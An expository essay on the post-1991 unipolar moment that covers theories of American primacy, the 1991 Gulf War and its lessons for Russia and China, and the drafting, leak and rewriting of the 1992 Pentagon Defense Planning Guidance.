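# The post-1991 unipolar moment and what the United States did with primacy

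## What unipolarity means and how large the American lead was

The unipolar moment usually means the period after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, when the United States was the world's only superpower. It lasted about two decades, though scholars disagree about when it ended and some doubt that it has. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union had led rival alliances, and each had to consider how the other would respond before using force. Once the Soviet Union was gone, no state could stop the United States in most of the world, and most of the other rich countries were its allies. Scholars still dispute what American governments did with that position, and whether the lack of a rival made them more careful or less.

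### The terms

Political scientists describe the world by counting its poles. A pole is a state that holds an unusually large share of the world's resources and excels in every component of power: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces and competent institutions. Using that definition, *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) counts four or more poles before 1945, two from about 1950 and one by the 1990s.

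*Unipolarity* is a distribution of power in which one state has far more capability than any other. The definition doesn't specify how that state behaves or whether others do what it wants. Other states remain independent, and the political scientist Nuno Monteiro pointed out in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that they may well go their own way on matters they care about more than the leader does. If the leader could control every other state's foreign policy, Monteiro would call it a hegemon, and his theory would no longer apply.

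Writers switch between two meanings of *primacy*: the position of the strongest state, and the strategy of trying to keep that position. The United States held the position in 1992, whatever its government intended. A government follows the strategy if, for example, it arms so heavily that no other state tries to catch up.

*Hard balancing* means building up arms or forming alliances to offset a stronger state's power, as the European coalitions against Napoleon did. *Soft balancing* means using diplomacy, institutions, economic measures or the denial of bases to make it harder for a stronger state to act, without confronting it militarily. A possible example is some American allies' effort to bring the United States into the International Criminal Court, which Ikenberry and colleagues described as an attempt to tie it down. Scholars dispute whether such measures are balancing or just ordinary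 diplomacy. States can also *bandwagon*, which means siding with the stronger state.

### Krauthammer's essay

The phrase "unipolar moment" is older than the Soviet collapse. Charles Krauthammer, a newspaper columnist, adapted *The Unipolar Moment* (1990) from a lecture he gave that September, some weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait. He thought the Kuwait crisis had already refuted most commentators' expectation that power would spread to Japan, China, a diminished Soviet Union, and Germany or a united Europe. Germany and Japan had mostly stayed out of sight despite their large economies, and he wrote that without American pressure there would have been no embargo and no troops in the Gulf. He called the coalition "pseudo-multilateralism" because he saw the United States as acting essentially alone and recruiting others for appearance, largely to satisfy American voters.

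Krauthammer did not expect unipolarity to last. He wrote that powers equal to the United States would appear "in perhaps another generation or so", and the world would again resemble the one before the First World War. He also wrote that American primacy might last three or four decades, or only one if Americans ruined their economy. He blamed the economic trouble of the time on low saving, low taxes and high consumption rather than military commitments, since defence took 5.4 percent of national output, compared with almost twice that under President Kennedy. He was less sure that Americans would want to be the sole superpower.

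Krauthammer also used the essay to recommend policy. He warned of "Weapon States", small and hostile countries with weapons of mass destruction, and named Iraq first, then North Korea and Libya. He wanted the United States to deny them technology, disarm those that acquired such weapons anyway, and build missile defences. He wrote that the alternative to unipolarity was chaos. Many later critics of American policy have accepted his description of 1990 but rejected his recommendations.

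### The size of the lead

In the late 1980s the Soviet Union still spent slightly more on its forces than the United States. *The Chart Page*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, put Soviet spending at $303 billion and American spending at $296 billion, with France third at $35 billion. By 2000 the United States was spending about six times as much as Russia. *Military expenditure and arms production* (Sköns, Loose-Weintraub and colleagues, 2001), the yearly survey of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, put the American share of the $798 billion world total at 37 percent and the Russian share at 6 percent.

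The table lists these figures alongside American government estimates republished by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. It also includes economic figures, some of them from *American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2002).

| Measure | About 1990 | About 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of world military spending | 27% in 1987, 36% in 1993 (Acronym Institute) | 37% in 2000 (Sköns and colleagues) |
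| Moscow's military spending as a share of Washington's | about 102% in the late 1980s (Air & Space Forces Magazine) | about 15% in 2000 (Sköns and colleagues) |
| American share of world output | 22–26% (Krauthammer) | 27.5% in 2006 (Ikenberry and colleagues) |
| Military spending as a share of American output | 5.4% in 1990 (Krauthammer) | 3.5% in 2002 (Brooks and Wohlforth) |

The sources count differently, so small changes between the columns mean little. America's share of world output hardly moved. Krauthammer put it at 22 to 26 percent for nearly the whole twentieth century, and the 2006 figure falls to 22.5 percent after a correction for price differences between countries. The military gap widened, mainly because other countries cut their spending more deeply. According to the Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, the United States cut its military budget by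 21 percent between 1986 and 1994, while the rest of the world cut by 41 percent. Spending by the states that the group classed as potential threats fell from $550 billion to $167 billion, partly because countries such as Poland left the list.

The size of the American lead over the second state depends on which estimate of Chinese military spending one uses. The American government estimated that China spent $75 billion in 1997, when the United States spent $276 billion, nearly four times as much. The Stockholm institute's figures for 2000 imply that China spent only about $24 billion, well below Russia, which itself spent less than a sixth of the American total.

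Budgets also understate the difference in quality. Brooks and Wohlforth reported that the United States spent three times as much on military research as the next six powers combined, and more than Britain or Germany spent on defence altogether. Its economy was twice the size of Japan's, the next largest. They compared this with Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which most people consider the nearest precedent. Britain led in trade and at sea, but France and Russia had bigger armies and outspent it, and by the early 1870s the American economy was as large as the British. No earlier leading state in modern history had been ahead on land, at sea and in wealth at the same time. In 2009 Ikenberry and colleagues wrote that no other state, or combination of states, could send a major force outside its own region without American help.

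Some scholars still rejected the term "unipolar". Samuel Huntington argued in 1999 that a truly unipolar power could settle important international problems alone, which the United States plainly could not. He called the world "uni-multipolar". Brooks and Wohlforth replied that he was holding the United States to a higher standard than anyone had applied to a great power before. Their reply seems right as a matter of definition, but Huntington had noticed that a state with no equal can still fail to get what it wants.

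### The nuclear limit

Russia's army decayed in the 1990s, but Russia kept its nuclear arsenal and could still destroy American cities. American dominance was therefore limited to conventional, or non-nuclear, forces.

Even a small nuclear arsenal may be enough to limit American power. Kenneth Waltz's *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) gives the example of China, which then had five to seven missiles able to hit almost any American target and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. An American president who wanted to destroy them first would have to be sure that the United States had counted every missile and that none would survive the strike. Waltz asked whether the United States would risk Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego on such a strike. He argued that two states have nuclear parity if each can still retaliate after being hit, even if their arsenals differ in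 size.

Others rated the American position higher. Brooks and Wohlforth listed "overwhelming nuclear superiority" among the country's advantages, and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States might be able to disarm Russia in a surprise attack. But that possibility is of little use to a president when a mistake would mean losing several cities. Monteiro took the Lieber and Press argument seriously but still classed Russia among the eight nuclear-armed states able to deter the United States, along with China, France, Britain, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. States without nuclear weapons knew they had no comparable protection.

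### Four predictions

Waltz was the leading figure in structural realism, which explains what states do by how power is distributed among them in a world without a government. He expected unipolarity to be short because dominant powers wear themselves out by taking on too many tasks abroad, and because weaker states arm or look for allies when they cannot be sure that a restrained power will stay restrained. He also expected the dominant power to misuse its position, since without a serious threat to discipline it, its foreign policy would follow domestic politics and ambition. Waltz thought the United States had already "behaved as unchecked powers have usually done".

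Waltz conceded that his theory could predict that a new balance would form but not when, which makes the forecast very hard to refute. He was more specific about Japan, which he expected to acquire nuclear weapons eventually, but it has not done so. Christopher Layne predicted in 1993 that new great powers would rise. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), he replied to his critics that the absence of a new balance did not show that nobody was trying to create one.

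William Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap. He argued that the lead was so wide that no major power would try to challenge it, so the system would be durable and peaceful. The main danger he saw was that the United States would lose interest and withdraw. He and Stephen Brooks later gave two reasons why the old pattern of balancing need not return. The first was geography. The United States lies behind two oceans, whereas China, Russia, Japan and Germany have strong neighbours who would be alarmed first if any of them armed on the scale needed to balance American power. The second was that earlier coalitions had formed to stop a state from becoming dominant, never to bring down one that already was.

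Waltz and Wohlforth both thought a balance of power would eventually return, but they differed over what motivates governments. If concentrated power alone frightens states, balancing should begin early and persist. But if governments weigh the burdens of balancing, and worry more about neighbors than about a country across the ocean, it may not begin for decades.

G. John Ikenberry argued that the outcome depended on how the leader behaved. He used the term *strategic restraint* for a leader limiting its own use of power, often by binding itself to rules and institutions, so that others accept its lead. The leader gives up some freedom of action, while weaker states gain a voice and some protection and so lose much of their reason to balance against it. The rules may also outlast the lead. Ikenberry and colleagues argued that a leader that expects to decline has reason to invest in rules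 that will protect it later, while one that thinks its dominance is nearly permanent may prefer to keep its freedom of action and accept the loss of goodwill.

Waltz did not believe that institutions bind the strong. He noted that President Nixon broke the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates in 1971, when it stopped serving American interests. Monteiro objected that the institutions Ikenberry described dated from the start of the Cold War, so any peace they produced came from the particular character of American leadership rather than from unipolarity.

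Monteiro agreed with Wohlforth that great powers would not fight each other, but he still forecast war. In the Cold War, a small state threatened by one superpower could turn to the other, and fear of a superpower clash gave both sides a reason to stop. With one great power left, a small state has no such sponsor. Most small states give in, but some would lose more by giving in than by resisting. They cannot be sure that the leader will stay content with the status quo, so they build up their forces. The leader opposes the buildup, and the dispute can lead to war even if the leader wanted only to preserve the status quo. By his count, the United States was at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years after the Cold War. Only nuclear-armed states could deter it, so a threatened government had reason to want the bomb, but trying to get one could provoke the attack it feared. If the leader withdrew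 instead, Monteiro expected wars among the other states.

Several of these predictions can be true together. For example, great powers may choose not to balance against the leader while it fights one small state after another. But Ikenberry and Waltz disagree about whether a state that no other state can check will restrain itself.

### One case

Modern history offers only one unipolar system, so comparing cases cannot show how far unipolarity itself explains what the United States did. Ikenberry and colleagues warned that it is hard to separate the effects of unipolarity in general from those of unipolarity in a world with nuclear weapons and many friendly democracies, and from those of unipolarity under the United States, with its own institutions and beliefs. Another country in the same position, or the United States under other presidents, might have acted quite differently. Monteiro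 added that the period was short and that the United States never tried general withdrawal, so there was almost no evidence against which to test his claims about withdrawal.

The individual episodes can still be informative. For each one, from the 1991 Gulf War to the use of financial sanctions, one can ask what the United States could have done, what it did, what held it back, and how others reacted. A large lead is often only a *permissive cause*, a condition that makes an act possible without being the reason for it. The reason is something else, such as a threat, a belief, or an election. Restraint also has to be explained case by case. If the United States left a weak state alone, that is evidence for Ikenberry's argument if its leaders felt bound by a rule, but not if they feared casualties or had no interest in the place.

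## The 1991 Gulf War and what rivals learned from it

On 2 August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, its small oil-rich neighbour, and within days announced that it had annexed the country. The war that drove Iraq out ended in February 1991, ten months before the Soviet Union dissolved, so strictly speaking it came slightly before the unipolar period. The Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear warheads and a veto in the United Nations Security Council. But Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted good relations with the United States and did not protect Iraq, which had bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union.

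### The coalition and the war

The Security Council condemned the invasion at once and soon imposed a trade embargo. On 29 November it authorised member states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left Kuwait by 15 January 1991. The Soviet Union voted in favour, and China abstained rather than use its veto. According to an article in War on the Rocks, China took this position because it wanted to end its isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Soviet cooperation also allowed the United States to move an armoured corps from Germany to Saudi Arabia without worrying about a Soviet attack in Europe.

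The air campaign began on 17 January and lasted about six weeks. Meanwhile the coalition secretly moved two corps westward, past the end of the Iraqi defences. On 24 February American marines attacked near the coast, while the main force swung around the Iraqi flank towards the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. President George H. W. Bush stopped the ground war after 100 hours.

*Victory Misunderstood*, by the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996), put the coalition's losses at 240 dead out of 795,000 troops, a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. Every published forecast had been at least three times too high. Nobody has a reliable count of the Iraqi dead. American military intelligence first estimated that 100,000 soldiers had died, with a very wide margin of error, and most later estimates are between 20,000 and 35,000. Bombing also killed perhaps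 3,000 civilians.

Other countries paid most of the American bill. The Pentagon put the extra cost of the war at $61 billion, and KRTV's *Gulf War Fast Facts* (2019) gives the allied share as about $54 billion, of which Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states paid $36 billion and Germany and Japan $16 billion. *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (1991), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that $44.5 billion had already arrived by the end of July 1991, nearly all of it in cash. Subtracting the allied share from the total leaves about $7 billion for the United States, but the Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars and Recent U.S. Overseas Military Operations* gives a net cost to taxpayers of only $4.7 billion, apparently because the Pentagon absorbed some costs in its ordinary budget.

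These payments count against Krauthammer's view that Washington recruited partners mainly for appearance. Although American forces did most of the fighting, they needed Saudi ports and airfields, and Congress might have been less willing to back the war if Americans had had to pay the full $61 billion. But paying gave the contributors little influence. Patrick Garrity's *Why the Gulf War Still Matters* (1993), a study for Los Alamos National Laboratory of reactions in more than two dozen countries, found that German and Japanese leaders had concluded that money alone would not get them a say in decisions about such wars.

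### Did technology decide it?

Much of the equipment was new to large-scale war. The F-117 stealth aircraft reflected so little radar energy that it could bomb Baghdad before the coalition had destroyed the city's air defences. Laser-guided bombs could hit a single bridge or aircraft shelter, though guided weapons of all kinds made up less than a tenth of what the coalition dropped. Satellite navigation let divisions cross featureless desert. Thermal sights, which detect heat, let American tank crews see Iraqi tanks at night and through blowing sand, often from too far away for the Iraqis to see them.

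Many officers and analysts concluded that a "revolution in military affairs" was under way. They expected precision air strikes to dominate future wars and the struggle for information to matter more than tanks breaking through a front. Lewis wrote in *The Persian Gulf War* that air power won, but he counted the helicopters that carried troops and supplies as air power, which makes the claim easier to defend.

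Biddle disagreed. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the Republican Guard lost less than a quarter of its tanks. Several of its divisions moved to cover the Iraqi retreat and fought when the Americans arrived. By his most cautious count, 600 Iraqi tanks resisted, more than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944.

Better tanks do not fully explain the low losses either. The marines mostly had 1960s tanks without thermal sights, yet they lost fewer tanks than the army did. At the army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the newest tanks usually lost to a skilled opponent whose vehicles simulated older Soviet tanks. Iraqi incompetence was not a full explanation either, since Biddle pointed out that earlier armies had fought about as badly and still inflicted at least ten times the losses.

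His own explanation was that new weapons made mistakes far more damaging. Republican Guard crews, for instance, piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles made the tanks easy to spot on the flat plain and did not stop tank rounds. Iraqi observation posts also failed to warn of the American approach. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to stay out of their vehicles and run for shelter when they heard explosions, so many of the tanks were probably empty when the ground attack came.

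Biddle tested this on the Battle of 73 Easting, in which three American cavalry troops with 68 armoured vehicles destroyed a Republican Guard brigade on 26 February. Researchers had reconstructed the movements of every vehicle in the battle, so they could rerun it in a computer simulation, changing one condition at a time.

| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost in Biddle's simulation |
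|---|---|---|
| Poor positions, no warning (as in 1991) | All | 2 |
| None | All | almost 50 |
| No warning | All | 5 |
| Poor positions | All | about 2 |
| Poor positions | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Poor positions, no warning | All the technology, but a straggling formation | more than 25 |

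With the same equipment and skill, the Americans lost almost 50 vehicles instead of 2 when the Iraqis avoided both mistakes. If the Iraqis made even one of them, the Americans still won with few losses. Biddle concluded that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but makes much less difference between two skilled ones.

These results come from a simulation of one battle, and Biddle acknowledged that simulation is not reality. Air power also played a substantial role in the simulation. When the simulated Americans had no thermal sights, removing their air supremacy as well raised their losses from 16 vehicles to 40.

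Daryl Press was more sceptical about the bombing. According to a critical blog post, Defense Statecraft's *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), he argued that six weeks of air attack had not seriously damaged the Iraqis' ability to manoeuvre, communicate or supply themselves. Nor, in his view, had it broken their morale or destroyed enough of their forces to explain the result. The blogger thought his evidence inconclusive. His evidence is stronger for the Republican Guard than for the army as a whole, which lost about 48 percent of its tanks to air attack. The conscripts at the border surrendered in large numbers after the bombing, although Biddle suspected that they had never wanted to fight.

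Biddle's account fits the evidence better than an explanation based on technology alone. It also means that the American lead was a great advantage against an army like Iraq's, but nobody could be sure how much it would help against a good one.

### Why the coalition stopped

By 28 February little stood between the coalition and Baghdad. The United States could have gone on to overthrow Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi dictator, and neither the Soviet Union nor anyone else could have stopped it by force.

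Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote that an advance on Baghdad would have exceeded the UN mandate, broken up the coalition and left the United States occupying a hostile country with no way out. They also wanted Iraq to remain strong enough to balance Iran. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War* describes American generals as unwilling to risk the prestige they had just recovered after Vietnam.

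This is only partly a case of strategic restraint in Ikenberry's sense. The mandate covered the liberation of Kuwait, and Arab governments had joined on those terms, so going further would have broken an understanding that made the war possible. But the rule also suited the administration's own interests, so it is hard to tell how much the rule mattered by itself. There is some evidence that it was not absolute. In January 1991 Secretary of State James Baker gave Iraq's foreign minister a warning that Garrity interpreted as a threat to expand American war aims if Iraq used weapons of mass destruction.

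Richard Lacquement argued in *Gulf War 'Success' Bred American Hubris* (RealClearHistory, 2022) that the United States damaged its own policy by ending the war haphazardly. Bush had publicly urged Iraqis to remove Saddam, and in March Shia in the south and Kurds in the north rose against him. The ceasefire terms let Iraq fly helicopters, which it used against the rebels while American troops stood nearby. The regime killed tens of thousands of people, and well over a million Kurds fled towards Turkey and Iran.

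Washington then settled on containment, keeping Saddam weak without removing him. The UN maintained the embargo and sent inspectors to destroy Iraq's unconventional weapons and long-range missiles, while American, British and at first French aircraft patrolled no-fly zones over the north and south. The Saudis preferred American troops to stay out of sight, and the Bush administration decided not to press for a permanent ground force in the Gulf. It arranged instead to store equipment there, hold exercises and sell arms. But the patrols needed airfields, so American aircraft stayed in Saudi Arabia until 2003, and Osama bin Laden made their presence one of his main grievances. The decision to limit the 1991 war led to a twelve-year military commitment that ended only with the 2003 invasion.

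### What foreign militaries concluded

Foreign officers had expected the coalition to win, but Garrity found that the speed of the victory and the low casualties left them anywhere from "surprised" to "stunned". No government planned to match American forces across the whole range of new technology. Most picked a few things they could afford, such as night-vision equipment, electronic warfare and guided munitions. Even Iran and North Korea still prepared more for war with their neighbours than with the United States. This roughly fits Wohlforth's argument, though a lack of money could also explain it.

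Foreign militaries also noticed what had gone badly. The coalition had struggled to find Iraq's mobile missile launchers, bad weather had hampered its aircraft, and decoys had fooled its pilots. The coalition had also needed about six months to build up its forces in Saudi Arabia, and Iraq had not disrupted the buildup.

### Russia

Soviet staff officers had forecast a "military-technical revolution" since the late 1970s. The war confirmed their theory just as their country was losing the means to act on it. According to Garrity, some officers on the Russian General Staff thought massed tank armies were obsolete and expected future wars to consist mainly of strikes from air and space on the systems that hold a country together, with no need to occupy territory. Other Russian officers disagreed, and the government could barely pay the forces it had.

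Russian planners worried more immediately that the United States might intervene with air power in a conflict on Russia's borders. Garrity described several ways they might respond. Russia could move light forces in before Washington reacted, disguise its role by using "volunteers" and local fighters, and make the Americans waste precision weapons on decoys. It could also treat a conventional attack on its command and warning systems as grounds for nuclear retaliation. In November 1993 Russia dropped the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

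Nuclear weapons therefore made up for some of Russia's conventional weakness, at little extra cost. Conventional modernisation took much longer. Russia began thoroughly reforming its forces only after its war with Georgia in 2008, and first fired long-range conventional cruise missiles in combat in Syria in 2015. In 2014 it seized Crimea with fast-moving troops who wore no insignia. This closely resembled the methods Garrity had described, though that doesn't prove Russia took them from the Gulf War.

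### China

Some Chinese leaders had believed that numbers and motivation could make up for inferior weapons, and even professional officers expected Iraq to draw the coalition into a long and costly war. Some of the equipment the coalition destroyed was Chinese. In March 1991, days after the ceasefire, China's top military body, the Central Military Commission, ordered an army-wide study of the war. Garrity reported that Chinese commanders publicly said their country was twenty to thirty years behind the West.

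As a result, China's leader, Jiang Zemin, introduced a new strategic guideline in January 1993. These guidelines set out what kind of war the Chinese armed forces should prepare for. The new one called for preparing for "winning local wars that might occur under modern especially high-technology conditions", as M. Taylor Fravel quotes it in the Jamestown Foundation's *China's New Military Strategy*. A local war is a short, limited one on China's periphery. Earlier guidelines had planned for an invasion of China itself.

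Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributes the change in China's military strategy to the Gulf War, not to a new threat. China's leaders thought at the time that their surroundings were safer than ever. He attributes the delay of almost two years to divisions in the party after Tiananmen. In MIT's *The (evolving) art of war*, he describes how the party had to reach a new consensus before the army could change its strategy.

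The 1993 guideline already treated preventing Taiwan's independence as the main task. Garrity, writing that year, found some Chinese discussion of how to deter American intervention but could not tell whether it mattered much. The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996 made deterring intervention more important. China, which regards Taiwan as part of its territory, began firing missiles into waters near the island after Taiwan's president visited the United States in 1995. It fired more in March 1996, shortly before Taiwan's first direct presidential election. President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups, and China had no good way of finding or hitting them. Taiwan's voters re-elected the president Beijing was trying to punish.

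After the crisis, China put more effort into weapons that could keep American forces at a distance, which the Pentagon later called "anti-access" weapons. It bought Russian destroyers armed with supersonic anti-ship missiles and built large numbers of mobile missiles that could reach American bases in Asia. It also developed the DF-21D, a ballistic missile designed to hit a moving aircraft carrier. In 1991 American forces had needed nearby bases and had trouble finding mobile launchers, and these weapons were meant to exploit both weaknesses. China could make American intervention near its coast much more dangerous without becoming a peer competitor.

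China made these changes slowly. The guideline came less than two years after the Gulf War, but the army did not issue new rules for joint operations by its land, sea and air forces until 1999. American commanders judged the DF-21D ready for initial use only at the end of 2010. The regional commands meant to run joint operations followed a reform announced in 2015, almost 25 years after the war. Poverty and backward industry caused some of the delay, so a richer rival might have adapted sooner.

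### The nuclear lesson

The most quoted foreign reaction to the war is "Don't fight the Americans without nuclear weapons." Garrity attributed it to an unnamed retired Indian army chief of staff and did not say when or where he said it. Later writers usually identify him as General Krishnaswamy Sundarji, though some name an Indian defence minister instead, and the wording varies. Sundarji had argued for an Indian nuclear deterrent long before 1991, so the quotation is better evidence of what one Indian strategist already thought than of what hostile governments learned from the war.

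Garrity suggested a more representative version of the lesson, that a state with nuclear weapons may not need to fight the Americans at all. India had no plans for a war with the United States. It had relied on its 1971 treaty with the Soviet Union to keep other countries out of any conflict with Pakistan, but that protection was now gone.

He also reported that Iraq, Iran, North Korea, Libya and Syria gave higher priority to ballistic missiles and weapons of mass destruction after the war. Most of them had such programmes before 1990, so the war can't have been why they started them. Iraq's chemical weapons had not deterred the coalition, which was a reason to want nuclear ones, but its unfinished nuclear programme had given the coalition more targets to bomb. Britain and France, which expected to fight alongside the United States, took a different view of nuclear weapons. British ministers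 doubted that nuclear weapons would deter a reckless dictator, and France planned to cut its nuclear missile submarines from six to four and spend more on satellites.

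## The 1992 Pentagon plan to prevent a new rival

While foreign officers studied the Gulf War, Pentagon officials were working out what the United States should do with its lead. In February 1992 they circulated a secret draft whose first objective was to stop any new rival from becoming as dangerous as the Soviet Union had been. The New York Times reported on the draft on its front page less than three weeks later.

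The draft was a Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document that the Pentagon prepares every two years. The armed services use it to draw up their budgets and decide what forces they need. It applies only to the Pentagon, so it does not set diplomatic or trade policy. This one covered fiscal years 1994 to 1999 and was the first since the Soviet collapse.

### The authors and their purpose

Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, wanted a new strategy, and the office of Paul Wolfowitz, his under secretary for policy, had to write it. Zalmay Khalilzad, a planner on Wolfowitz's staff, usually gets the credit for the February draft, but he built on earlier text by Abram Shulsky and other officials, according to *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008), a National Security Archive collection of declassified drafts with commentary. Shulsky had already called the United States "the world's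 sole superpower" in September 1991, while the Soviet Union still existed, and wanted it to stay a generation ahead in weapons.

They also had a military budget to defend, because many Democrats in Congress wanted to spend the savings from the end of the Cold War at home. In an interview for James Mann's *The True Rationale*, a 2004 newspaper article, Wolfowitz recalled fearing that people would want to bring all the troops home and abandon the American position in Europe. Khalilzad gave his account in The National Interest's *Was the Iraq War Conceived in a Secret 1992 Document?* President Bush had settled on a "base force" of at least 1.6 million troops, but Khalilzad thought he had never made clear what it was for. Cheney believed that the United States had disarmed too quickly after both world wars and suffered for it.

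### The draft of 18 February

The New York Times' *Excerpts From Pentagon's Plan* (1992) is the fullest legible text of the plan, because the Defense Department later blacked out passages the newspaper had already printed. The plan's first objective was "to prevent the re-emergence of a new rival", on former Soviet territory or elsewhere. To achieve it, the United States would keep any hostile power from dominating a region with enough resources to make its ruler a global power. The drafters listed four such regions: Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet Union and Southwest Asia, which included the Persian Gulf. They were thinking of a rival that would grow by taking over its neighbours, as Germany and Japan had tried to do in the Second World War.

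The draft Defense Planning Guidance proposed three ways to discourage potential competitors. The United States would show them that they could protect their legitimate interests without seeking a larger role. It would give enough weight to the interests of "the advanced industrial nations" that they would not challenge American leadership or try to overturn the political and economic order. And it would keep the means of "deterring potential competitors from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role".

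The industrial nations were mostly American allies, so the plan covered friendly states as well as hostile ones, although the methods differed. The drafters praised the integration of Germany and Japan into an American-led security system, but many people at the time expected both to become competitors. The drafters also wanted to prevent purely European defence arrangements that would undermine NATO, the American-led military alliance, and to discourage "Indian hegemonic aspirations" in South Asia.

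The promise to respect other countries' interests resembles Ikenberry's strategic restraint, but Khalilzad and his colleagues offered no rules that would bind the United States to it. They also kept the option of acting alone "when collective action cannot be orchestrated". Allies would have had to trust Washington to keep respecting their interests.

A second objective was to deal with regional conflicts, the spread of nuclear and other unconventional weapons, terrorism and threats to Gulf oil. The draft stated that the United States could not be the world's policeman but would keep "pre-eminent responsibility" for choosing which wrongs to address.

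### The leak

Patrick Tyler of the New York Times published the story on 8 March. His source thought American strategy should be debated in public. Patrick Buchanan, a conservative commentator challenging Bush for the Republican nomination, called the draft "a formula for endless American intervention" in quarrels where the country had no vital interest, as Tyler reported in *Lone Superpower Plan* (1992). Senator Joseph Biden, a Democrat, shared some of the draft's aims, such as stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction. But he objected to a "Pax Americana" enforced by American arms and wanted to act through the United Nations. A spokesman for Bill Clinton's campaign called the draft an excuse for big budgets.

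John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in *Pentagon Cool to U.S. Sharing Its Power* that an open attempt to preserve American superiority would defeat itself, because other countries would arm as a hedge. Krauthammer, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Lone Superpower* (1992), predicted instead that two allies, Germany and Japan, would stay militarily small as long as they could rely on American power. Krauthammer has been closer to the truth about Germany and Japan, neither of which built forces to rival America's. Steinbruner's warning fits China better, although China had other reasons to arm, above all Taiwan.

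Officials elsewhere in the government were angry too. One told Tyler that it was a "dumb report" and not American policy, as he reported in *Senior U.S. Officials Assail Lone-Superpower Policy* (1992). Lawrence Eagleburger, the deputy secretary of state, reportedly told Indian visitors to disregard the passage about their country. The Pentagon's spokesman called the paper a low-level draft that Cheney had not seen. But the memorandum sent with it, Dale Vesser's *FY 94-99 Defense Planning Guidance Sections for Comment* (1992), was addressed to Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the heads of the military departments. In private Cheney was delighted. By Khalilzad's account, he said that month, "You've discovered a new rationale for our role in the world."

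### The rewriting

Wolfowitz's deputy, Lewis "Scooter" Libby, rewrote the draft that spring. In January 1993, days before Clinton took office, the Pentagon published a version without the detailed force requirements as Cheney's *Defense Strategy for the 1990s* (1993). The table compares the published version with the February draft on three points.

| Subject | Draft of 18 February 1992 | Published version, January 1993 |
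|---|---|---|
| Rivals | First objective: "to prevent the re-emergence of a new rival" | Third goal: "to preclude any hostile power from dominating a region critical to our interests" |
| Allies | Respect their interests "to discourage them from challenging our leadership" | Strengthen shared defence, which "avoids the renationalization of security policies" |
| Acting alone | When others' action "cannot be orchestrated" | When the international reaction is "sluggish or inadequate" |

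The first change, no longer making the prevention of a rival the first goal, is smaller than it looks. Cheney still wrote that the strategy would help "preclude the emergence of a hostile power" as threatening as the Soviet Union. The February draft had called for the ability to rebuild large forces so that "a potential rival could not hope to" gain military predominance quickly. In 1993 that ability still served as a signal that "no potential rival could quickly or easily gain" it.

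Libby changed the treatment of allies more. The worry about independent military powers remained in the term "renationalization", which meant countries such as Germany and Japan going back to planning their defence separately. But Cheney now expected allies to take the lead in some crises and urged Japan and South Korea to strengthen their own defences. The sentences against European-only arrangements and about India disappeared. Almost nothing changed on acting alone. Libby told Cheney that he had looked for "more defensible" language, not a different policy.

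The list of critical regions also changed to include Latin America and exclude the former Soviet Union, probably because the Bush administration now hoped to bring a democratic Russia into the Western defence community.

Press reports in May suggested that the Pentagon had backed down, but Wolfowitz told Cheney that month that the new draft was "still a rather hard-hitting document which retains the substance you liked", according to the National Security Archive. Although Wolfowitz had some reason to play down the changes, because Cheney was his superior and had admired the original, a comparison of the two drafts mostly supports his description.

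### Blueprint or summary?

Mann thinks the plan was radical and that Libby made it more so. The February draft was about blocking competitors, though none were in sight. Libby's version, as Mann reads it, called for a lead so great that no country would think it worth trying to catch up. He traces the Iraq war of 2003 to the same vision of using military superiority to shape the future, and to hints in both drafts about acting before a threat had grown.

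The historian Hal Brands sees much less of a break. He argues that Bush and his advisers had believed since 1989 that the United States should stay heavily involved abroad and keep unmatched military forces. The collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe and the Gulf War strengthened that belief, and the draft expressed it more bluntly than politicians would have. Brands thinks the quarrel inside the government was largely about tone.

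Much of the record supports Brands. When the story broke, a senior military official told The Christian Science Monitor, in *US Seen as Only World Superpower*, that the draft matched Cheney's public statements. In April the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy for the president, returned Libby's text with only modest edits, some to match Bush's coming speeches. But the staff were reviewing the rewritten version, so their approval does not show that the White House would have accepted the February passages on allies and India, which other officials had disowned. The evidence for Brands's view is stronger on military superiority and the right to act alone than on treating friends as potential rivals.

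The published text only partly supports Mann's stronger claim. Cheney wanted American forces to "dominate the military-technological revolution", but he was also cutting more than a million military and civilian posts, and he accepted that a new global threat might appear. The idea of a permanent, unbeatable lead comes more from Mann's interviews and his reading of phrases such as "strategic depth", Cheney's term for the country's safe margin over any enemy.

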